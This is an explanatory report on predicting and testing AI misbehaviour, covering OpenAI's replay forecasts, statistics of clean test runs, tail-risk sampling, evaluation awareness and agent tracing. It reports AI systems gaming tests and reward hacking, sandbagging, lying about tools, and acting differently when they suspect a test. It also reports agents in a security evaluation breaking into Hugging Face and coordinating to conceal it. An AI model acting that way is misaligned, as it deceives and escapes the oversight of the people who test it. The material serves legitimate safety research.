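### How close the forecast rates came

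To measure the distance between a forecast rate and an observed rate, Williams and colleagues divide the larger by the smaller:

error = max(r₁ / r₂, r₂ / r₁)

They call this the symmetric multiplicative error because forecasts of half and twice the true rate both score 2. Simple subtraction would make errors in rare categories look negligible. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across all forecasts. If a failure occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with this error would be 15 or about 6.7.

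Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were much better than this and some much worse. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
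| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The method's best forecast was for lying about tools, which tripled to almost exactly the predicted rate. A manager who saw that forecast before release would have had good reason to delay. But the simulation also predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear and that fabricated facts would halve. Calculator hacking instead tripled, and fabricated facts became more common.

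For GPT-5.4, the simulation had only a slightly lower median error than assuming that nothing changes: just under 1.5, compared with just over 1.5. Both figures are calculated from the published rates for all 20 categories. Many of these rates hardly differed between the two models, so the old rate was already a good guess.

### What the preregistered tests showed

Researchers preregister a study by recording their predictions and statistical tests before they see the results, so that they cannot later pick the test that makes their predictions look best. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI had already released the model by then, so the new forecasts could not have informed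 that decision.

The registered tests use a different score from the multiplicative error. If a grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate was p, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A low score means the observed count was unsurprising given the forecast. The researchers averaged the scores over the categories. The p-value below is the probability that an advantage at least as large would arise if chance alone decided which method won each category.

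| Forecasts | Against assuming the old rate | Against the older prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes known | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The researchers found and corrected two mistakes after they had the outcomes. One was in the estimates from the older prompts, and fixing it made those estimates stronger. They had also copied the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of an unchanged rate look much worse than it was.

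After these corrections, the simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing changes, and its average score was slightly worse. It did beat the older prompts, but Williams and colleagues caution against calling this result confirmatory because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes. The pre-release forecasts, which are closest to what a manager would have had, did not significantly beat either alternative.

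The score gives most weight to common failures, so a few categories determine the first comparison, and the test provides little evidence about rarer categories, which may include the most harmful ones. If the fabricated facts category were excluded, the simulation would have been ahead on average. This is not a reason to discount the result, since a critic could equally exclude lying about tools, where the simulation did best.

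The simulation was more useful where rates changed a lot. It had a smaller multiplicative error than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Nobody knows before release which categories will change. A developer can still compare the forecast with the old rate and investigate large differences, as long as it doesn't take a small difference as reassurance.

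The third registered prediction was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. An audit of about 700,000 real replies found none. The conclusion depends on the researchers' stated but untested assumption that the audit detects any new behaviour that appears at least ten times.

*OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, a news report from The Decoder, gives the 92% and 54% figures and mentions that the team committed to its GPT-5.4 forecasts in advance. It omits the comparison with the old rate, which was the method's hardest test.

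### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation software differs from production, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separate the two causes with a further replay. After the release of GPT-5.4, they collected real conversations with it, removed its replies and had it write them again. Since the model and the conversations are the same, any difference from the observed rate must come from the difference in software or from random variation.

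In an invented example, a new model commits some fault 12 times per 100,000 replies when it replays the old model's conversations, 18 times when it replays its own conversations, and 36 times in production. The forecast is too low by a factor of 3 (36/12), which is the product of a factor of 2 from the software (36/18) and a factor of 1.5 from the mix of conversations (18/12).

The two errors can also offset each other. If the replay of the old conversations had given 27 instead of 12, the mix would still contribute an error of a factor of 1.5, but in the opposite direction, and the forecast would be off by a factor of only 36/27, or 1.33. An accurate forecast can therefore hide two sizeable errors, which may not offset each other in the next release.

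For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the software, including the one for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfectly realistic environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5. They suspect the errors arose mainly because they generated the replies with different software from that used in production, a problem they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software but cannot control what people will ask. The published forecasts do not yet show how much the fix helped.

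A developer can run part of this check before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, compares replayed GPT-5.4 results with real ones. Because the results differed, the company calls the method experimental and warns of "sometimes significant biases" in its estimates. The card forecasts that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break the harassment policy before the company's other safeguards acted on them.

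The mix of conversations matters too. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the opposite was true of the categories that varied most. OpenAI also changed its models' instructions during those weeks, so users did not cause all of the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but they now think the most recent conversations may give better forecasts.

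### Replaying the work of an agent

To replay a chat, the new model needs only the conversation so far, but an agent also needs its tools, whose results depend on files and services that have changed since the original run. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems would risk the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues worked on this problem with roughly 120,000 trajectories that OpenAI employees had produced using Codex, the company's coding agent. They used GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools and gave it four aids. The right-hand column applies each aid to the shop's refund agent.

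| Aid | How the simulator uses it | Equivalent for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | It returns the same result for the same call and adapts the result for a similar one. It can also reproduce a failure, such as a service that was down. | The order record and the payment timeout that the old agent received |
| The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated copy | It runs commands that need no outside connection and returns the real output. | A copy of the order database from the day of the conversation |
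| A store of tool calls and results from other conversations | It looks up what a given tool usually returns. | Typical replies from the payment system, including errors |
| Read-only access to network services | It checks what a service would probably have returned, without changing anything. | A look-up of the courier's delivery record |

The date of the database copy can change the correct decision. If the shop replayed a 30-day-old conversation against today's database, a toaster delivered 9 days before the complaint would appear to have arrived 39 days ago, and a correct agent would refuse the refund.

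To measure realism, the researchers showed another model, the discriminator, two continuations of the same conversation and asked it which was real. One was the original run and the other was a replay with simulated tools. The discriminator mistook the replay for the real run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-5.4 was both the tool simulator and the discriminator. A model may miss unrealistic details that it would itself produce, so a different discriminator might do better. The researchers also refined the instructions for both roles over eight rounds, improving each against the other. GPT-5.5 produced the replays and GPT-5.4 the originals, so differences between the models could have biased the discriminator's choice in either direction. The 49.5% result is good evidence that the aids help, but weaker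 evidence that the replays can't be told apart from the originals.

A simulated tool's response can also look real without being correct, as Liu and colleagues' tests showed. Running commands in a copy of the code avoids much of this problem, but the risk remains for services the simulator can only read, such as a payment system.

A more direct check is to see whether the replay reproduces known rates of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI, when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding work, its rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". This supports using the simulator to compare models, but it tests only the software, because the model and the tasks were the same as in the real work.

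OpenAI used the method before it released GPT-5.5. According to the company's report on that model, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, almost always in minor ways. In some runs it treated existing work as its own, or changed code when the user had only asked a question. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases and neither reached level 4. Deployers can use details like these to choose specific instructions and permissions to test.

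By September 2026, OpenAI was using replay to compare newer models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI cautions that the result applies more to use by its own staff than to use by customers. The graders also relied on the models' written reasoning, and the system card finds that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the fall in flags could reflect less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour.

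### The limit of replaying a single response

Each replay stops after one response. A chat model's response is one message, while a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. Either way, the test does not show what the user would have done next.

Replay does not test whether a customer could persuade the refund agent to change its answer. A new model may correctly refuse to refund the lamp, and the replay will record a success, but the real customer might have objected twice more until the agent gave in. A simulated customer can continue the argument, which is one reason to keep scenario tests alongside replay.

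The shop could sample a later point in the conversation, after several objections, but the earlier replies would then be the old model's. The old model may have hinted that an exception was possible, for example, when the new model would never have done so. The new model's response would show how it handles an inherited mistake, but not how often it would make one like it itself.

Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That result favors the simpler method for the faults they counted, most of which a grader can see in a single message. It is less convincing for faults that build up gradually, such as encouraging a user to depend on the model, which the forecast for GPT-5.4 underestimated by a factor of three. The study does not establish whether the missing turns caused that error.

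Old conversations also cannot contain requests that only a new ability would prompt. If the shop lets its agent change delivery addresses, customers will begin to ask for that, and no stored conversation will show how they ask. OpenAI presents replay as an addition to adversarial testing, both for this reason and because its experiments could not measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The shop has far fewer conversations to replay, so it could measure only much more common faults. An advantage of replay is that models seldom recognise it as a test, and a detector labelled replayed and real conversations as tests about equally often.

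### Public conversations and other laboratories

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations.

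The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. The second figure is higher than the median of 1.5 because a few large errors pull up the average. Predictions from WildChat were right about which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders can therefore use WildChat to get a rough idea of which failures are common, but it is a poor guide to small differences between models.

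In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the experiment more widely with five OpenAI models. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replies at about the rate seen in production, even though the conversations were two or three years old and came from models that did not do it. But in six categories that they linked to agents' work, including false claims about tools or finished tasks, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and some were just a greeting. Such material is likely to be of little use to someone deploying agents.

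Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either, and OpenAI's graders use it to detect deception. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the graders, the average error in the categories of misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. With the larger set of models, Sheahan and Carroll found an increase from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error for concealed uncertainty rose much more than the average, roughly tripling. A grader that sees only a confident answer has little way of knowing that the model had doubts.

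All these measures of accuracy come from OpenAI, which tested its own models with its own graders. Williams and colleagues encourage other laboratories to test how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour. They point out that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models especially well, because it consists of old conversations with ChatGPT.

Sheahan and Carroll extended the replay to other companies' models. They collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four laboratories, including OpenAI, and used GPT-5.4 to flag any apparent misalignment. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates risky scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

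The agreement between two such different tests is striking, but it does not replicate the forecasts. Sheahan and Carroll had no production data from the other companies, so they could only compare the two tests with each other. They suggest that both methods may be picking up ordinary weaknesses, such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals, rather than the serious misconduct that Petri looks for. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. To replicate the original result, another developer would have to record its forecasts before a release and publish the rates it observed afterwards.

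## What a clean test result does and does not show

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent through 300 simulated conversations and the grader finds no violations. Even if the grader is perfect, the manager needs four more premises to conclude that the agent is safe to release.

| Premise | How it could be false for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The test had enough runs to expose any failure that matters. | The agent pays a refund twice in one conversation out of 2,000. |
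| The runs covered the situations of real use. | No simulated customer tried to return a gift. |
| The agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. | The agent kept to the policy because it recognised the simulated customer. |
| The test environment was closed. | The test version of the refund tool sent payments to the real card company. |

### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent fails in a proportion p of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 runs without a failure, and an agent that fails more often has a smaller chance. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 clean runs therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, but they don't rule out lower rates.

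The general rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10,000 conversations | Chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 97% |
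| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 5% |

Under this bound, the agent may never fail, but the manager cannot rule out a 1% failure rate, which would mean 100 failures a day. That might be tolerable if each failure is a clumsy explanation, but not if it is a second payment.

The rule holds only if the runs are independent. Suppose the shop repeats 30 scenarios ten times each, and the agent either always or never fails a given scenario. The repeats then add no information, and the 300 clean runs support a bound of only about 10%. A weak grader also loosens the bound. If it catches half of failures, the bound for 300 independent clean runs doubles from 1% to 2%.

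Repeating a test until a batch comes back clean can also produce a false result. An agent with a 1% failure rate has a 4.9% chance of passing one batch of 300 runs, but about an even chance of passing at least one of 14 batches. An engineer who makes a trivial edit to the instructions after each failed batch could therefore get a clean result from essentially the same agent. If a batch contains one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 runs.

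Some failures are too rare for ordinary sampling to find. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time. The shop would see such a failure about once every three years, but a developer whose model handled a billion conversations a day would see it 100 times a day.

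A request that a tester has already tried can also produce rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One request was for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They first collected one answer to each request, with the model choosing the most likely continuation at every step, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

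| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling more answers per request also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 tries per request.

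The figures in the right-hand column may be somewhat too high, because a model graded the answers and even a tiny rate of false alarms adds up over 10,000 tries. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report a harmful answer to 63% of requests, even for a model that never gave one. But the same grader scored all five models, and the low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader's false alarms were much rarer than that.

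### Sampling risky cases more often

A tester can study rare failures with fewer runs by deliberately making them more common and then correcting the count. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Angell and colleagues build an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more readily, and sample answers from the copy. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The estimated failure rate is

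(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where k is the number of answers, h(xᵢ) is 1 if the grader flags answer xᵢ and 0 if not, p is the answer's probability under the original, and q is its probability under the copy.

Suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives it once in five. About 100 of 500 samples from the copy will contain it. Each of these is weighted by the ratio of the two rates, 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, the correct rate for the original. A tester who took 500 samples from the original would miss the answer about 95% of the time.

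Angell and colleagues make the copy by comparing the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding a multiple of the average difference while the model writes. If the copy differs too much from the original, a few heavily weighted answers dominate the estimate and make it unstable. The researchers therefore mix in some of the original's probabilities, or switch to the original after the first few words.

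Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across all their experiments, including tests for flattery and invented facts, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, their comparison on the harmful requests included only those for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained at least one harmful answer. The smallest estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, therefore have no independent check.

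The method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A shop that rents its model from a developer does not have this access. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models without extended reasoning. They outline an extension to whole conversations with a simulated user, but it multiplies the correction factors from every turn, which could make the estimates much less stable.

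The shop can still apply the idea to situations instead of answers. Suppose 2% of its customers ask about two orders at once, and the agent might refund the wrong one. The shop devotes 500 of its 1,000 test runs to such customers, and the agent fails ten of those runs and none of the others. The raw failure rate is 1%, but the test overrepresents these customers. The agent fails 2% of their runs and they make up 2% of all customers, so the corrected estimate is 0.04%, or four failures a day. If the shop had sampled its customers in their normal proportions, only about 20 runs would have involved two orders, and the shop would have missed the fault about two times in three.

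The 500 clean runs with ordinary customers still leave an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate, or nearly 60 failures a day. Weighted sampling gives a precise estimate for the cases a tester already suspects, but leaves fewer runs for the cases that seem safe. Williams and colleagues propose this sampling as an addition to replay. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to choose the conversations most worth evaluating.

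### Situations the tests left out

The 3/n rule applies only to situations like those in the test, and even small differences can greatly change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most dangerous rewording.

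A tester can use this variation to predict the worst case among future requests. If a proportion F of test requests carry a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − F^n. For example, if one request in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests will exceed it. Angell and colleagues estimated the risks from 30% of the rewordings and accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. The test was favourable because they split the rewordings at random and both parts came from the same 309 requests.

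Usage changes after release. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, added tools and the seasons as possible causes, and they treat their forecasts as valid only for the kind of traffic they sampled. They also warn that success across several GPT-5 models is not evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate if a model's capabilities increased suddenly.

Suppose the shop's 300 clean runs reflect the requests it receives in November. In January, a fifth of its customers want to return gifts, and the agent mishandles 5% of those requests because the person complaining is not the person who paid. The overall failure rate is now 1%, but the November test provided no information about gift-return failures. Weighted sampling would not have helped, because there were no gift returns to sample.

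Longer runs are also more likely to include a violation. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a violation, a ten-step test run fails 0.1% of the time, but a 200-step working session fails about 2% of the time. After incidents with a long-running model it used internally, OpenAI concluded that tests should match the mix and length of real runs. It built new tests from the incidents and found that improvement on them led to safer behaviour in production.

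### Whether a model can recognise a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it can detect that it is being tested, or when its output states that it is. If this awareness changes the model's behaviour, no number of test runs will show how it ordinarily behaves.

By 2025, researchers had good evidence that models can tell when they are being tested. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' transcripts. The models picked up on cues such as synthetic web pages and certain formatting, but they tended to label too many transcripts as tests.

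Williams and colleagues use three measures, which capture different things:

- **Detection.** A separate copy of the model reads a finished trajectory and decides whether it came from a test or from real use. This measures how recognisable the test is to a model that someone has asked to look.
- **Stated awareness.** A monitor reads the tested model's reasoning and looks for explicit statements that this is a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.
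- **Metagaming.** A monitor looks for reasoning about the oversight process, such as how someone will grade or reward the answer. A model can do this without stating that it is in a test.

They applied all three to GPT-5.2, using real ChatGPT conversations, replays of such conversations and six groups of conventional tests. Two of the six groups concern misconduct. Scheming tests check whether a model secretly pursues its own goal, and reward-hacking tests check whether it cheats to get a high score.

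| Source of the trajectories | Detection | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

Replay therefore comes much closer to real use than conventional tests do. The detector often relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms in real conversations mostly involved people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

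The near-perfect detection rates do not show that GPT-5.2 was thinking about being tested. In the ability tests, the detector recognised almost every trajectory, but the model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. However, the two reasoning-based measures miss any awareness the model does not write down.

The replay figures also come from ordinary chat. For agents, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool results can reveal that an environment is artificial. It also notes that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so a deployer cannot assume that a measurement of awareness still holds after a change of model.

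The problem is worse in later models. The newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it wrote less reasoning overall. Apollo Research independently tested Astra and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness of being tested.

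### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. To find out whether recognising the test affects its behaviour, researchers have to change the model's awareness, or its beliefs about the test, and see whether its behaviour changes.

Two experiments suggest that some models behave better because they suspect a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes removing the passages of a model's reasoning that mentioned a test, which increased covert misbehaviour. Anthropic suppressed a pattern of internal activity linked to evaluation awareness in one of its models, according to a passage from the model's system card in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, an online discussion thread. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Suppressing other patterns, including random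 ones, had much smaller effects, which makes it less likely that the intervention had simply damaged the model.

An OpenAI study found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable real situations, drawn from records of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The test measured whether an agent respects a warning it comes across during a long task. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

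According to Infobae, the models wrote that they suspected a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Exame (2026) cautions that these figures measure only written suspicions and do not prove that a model deliberately hid anything.

Infobae reports an overall success rate of 46.1%, but the rate varied widely with what the models thought was being tested. It was 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. A likely reason is that an agent watching for planted instructions may mistake a genuine warning for one and ignore it.

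These figures alone could not establish the cause, since a confusing scenario might produce both a wrong guess and a failure, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling an agent only that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong objective lowered that rate. This is good evidence that beliefs about the objective can change behaviour, but weaker evidence that they explain the whole gap, because the researchers could match test cases with real ones only approximately and some test cases may have been harder.

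A test can therefore overstate or understate how often an agent fails. It still helped to compare models, since OpenAI found that those with better scores also tended to do better in production. The shop could use such a test to choose between two agents, but it would need records of real conversations to estimate how often either one fails.

Tests of dangerous abilities raise a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks a model might do this because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or because a weak result would improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. A clean result could therefore mean either that the model cannot do something harmful or that it chose not to show that it can.

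Anthropic has responded by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts and giving them realistic infrastructure, though it also intends to keep other kinds of evidence. The shop can similarly replace obvious cues, such as customers named "Test User" or order numbers that run from 1 to 300. It can then check the result with a discriminator like the one Williams and colleagues used to tell replayed coding work from the original. The shop should also try Hsu and Arnesen's experiment on its own agent, because a score that changes when the stated purpose changes is a poor guide to behaviour with real customers.

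### When a test reaches live systems

Testers usually assume that an agent's actions in a test can't affect anyone outside it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the agents coordinated through a hidden message board and worked together to conceal what they had done. According to Business Standard, OpenAI found that the models had become focused on solving the evaluation and had tried to get information about it.

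Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. The Next Web reports that it found three incidents in which Claude models reached the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic said this happened because a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests, had left the test systems connected to the internet.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, months before the review. In those months, anyone who looked only at the scores could have believed the tests had caused no harm, because a grader that checks whether an agent completed its task does not record what happened on somebody else's server.

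Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If incidents occurred at random, a reviewer examining 10,000 runs would find none about 81% of the time. But a configuration fault can affect many runs at once, so checking the configuration before testing makes more sense than waiting for an incident to appear in a sample.

For an agent with internet access, the tester should block every outside connection by default and have an engineer confirm, from inside the test system, that the block works. If two organisations run a test together, one named person should be responsible for that check. The tester should also keep the expected answers and the grader's code out of the agent's reach, and log network traffic on a system the agent cannot alter.

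These precautions matter more as tests become more realistic. If a test refund tool uses the real payment service, the agent has fewer cues that it is in a test, but a mistake moves real money. The shop can instead build a stand-in that copies the real service's format, delays and error messages but holds no valid payment credentials. After each batch of tests, the shop should check the payment company's records to confirm that no request arrived.

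## Recording an agent's actions and finding the cause of a failure

When a test or a complaint shows that an agent has done something wrong, engineers read the trace to find out why. Monitoring software builds a trace from spans, each of which records one operation, such as a model call, a tool call or a handover to another agent or a person. A span holds the operation's start and end times, its input and output, the versions of the software involved and the identifier of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to.

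In the run below, a customer wants to return a coffee machine but keep the grinder she ordered with it. The machine cost more than $200, so a staff member must approve the refund.

| Span | Parent | Kind | Time | Input | Output | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Whole run | 10:00:00–10:04:02 | Request to return the coffee machine from order 7702 | $240 refunded | Agent release 14 |
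| 2 | 1 | Model call | 10:00:01–10:00:03 | Instructions, customer's message | Request to look up order 7702 | Model B, instructions 31 |
| 3 | 1 | Tool call | 10:00:03–10:00:05 | Order number | Coffee machine $210, grinder $30, delivered 12 days ago | Order tool 3.2 |
| 4 | 3 | Query to the courier | 10:00:04–10:00:05 | Parcel number | Delivery date | Courier interface 5 |
| 5 | 1 | Model call | 10:00:05–10:00:08 | Everything so far | Proposal to refund $240 | Model B, instructions 31 |
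| 6 | 1 | Handover to staff | 10:00:08–10:03:55 | Proposal and order record | Approval 881, from employee 12 | Approval form 4 |
| 7 | 1 | Model call | 10:03:55–10:03:57 | Everything so far | Request to refund $240 | Model B, instructions 31 |
| 8 | 1 | Tool call | 10:03:57–10:03:59 | Order 7702, $240, approval 881 | Refund created, with a reference number | Refund tool 2.0 |
| 9 | 1 | Model call | 10:03:59–10:04:02 | Everything so far | Message that $240 is on its way | Model B, instructions 31 |

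The refund should have been $210. In span 5 the model included the grinder, and in span 6 the employee approved the sum although the order record showed both prices.

Span 4 belongs to span 3 because the order tool made the query itself. If the delivery date were wrong, these two spans would show whether the error came from the courier or the tool. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) splits a handover between agents into two spans, one for sending and one for receiving. If a message never arrives, the trace has a sending span with no matching receiving span.

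### Common formats for traces

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording how software runs. Its conventions for generative AI give spans common names, so tools from different companies can read the same trace. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, for example, the name of a model-call span combines the operation with the requested model. Other conventions cover agents and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools.

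The conventions are still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August they were still labelled "Development" and had no official release there. A list of changes from the database company Greptime (2026) shows that version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A search for the old name would miss every newer record, so a deployer should store the version of the conventions with each trace.

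*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) sorts records by what they describe. Cognitive records hold the model's prompts, replies and any reasoning it returns, as in spans 2, 5, 7 and 9. Operational records hold the agent's own function calls, with their duration and whether they succeeded. Contextual records hold exchanges with outside systems, such as the query to the courier. All three types share identifiers and timestamps, so an engineer can trace a proposal in the model's text to the payment that followed.

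However, AgentTrace stores summaries of a function's inputs and results, such as the number of inputs and the type of result. A summary of span 8 could omit the $240 and show only that the refund tool received three inputs and returned a record after two seconds. AlSayyad and colleagues report no measurements of how well the system works.

### What an engineer needs to reconstruct a decision

To explain span 5, an engineer needs to know what the model received as well as what it wrote. The engineer also needs to know which version of each part of the deployment was in use. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) points out that a change to any part can change the run.

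| What to keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Instructions and all other input to each model call | Engineers cannot tell whether the model ignored the rule on partial returns or never received it. |
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Engineers repeat the case with today's agent, which gets it right, and dismiss the complaint. |
| Approvals, with the person, order, amount and number of uses | A proper refund looks unauthorised, or one approval covers two refunds. |
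| Intermediate files | The agent overwrites its calculation, and nobody can see where the grinder's price came in. |
| State before and after each action | Engineers cannot tell whether the tool created one refund or two. |

The model's input can differ from the full conversation, because many harnesses replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which such summaries kept 17% of users' constraints on average. A customer may have written "keep the grinder" 50 messages earlier, and the summary may have left it out. If the trace holds the conversation but not the summary, an engineer will think the model disregarded a request that was missing from its input.

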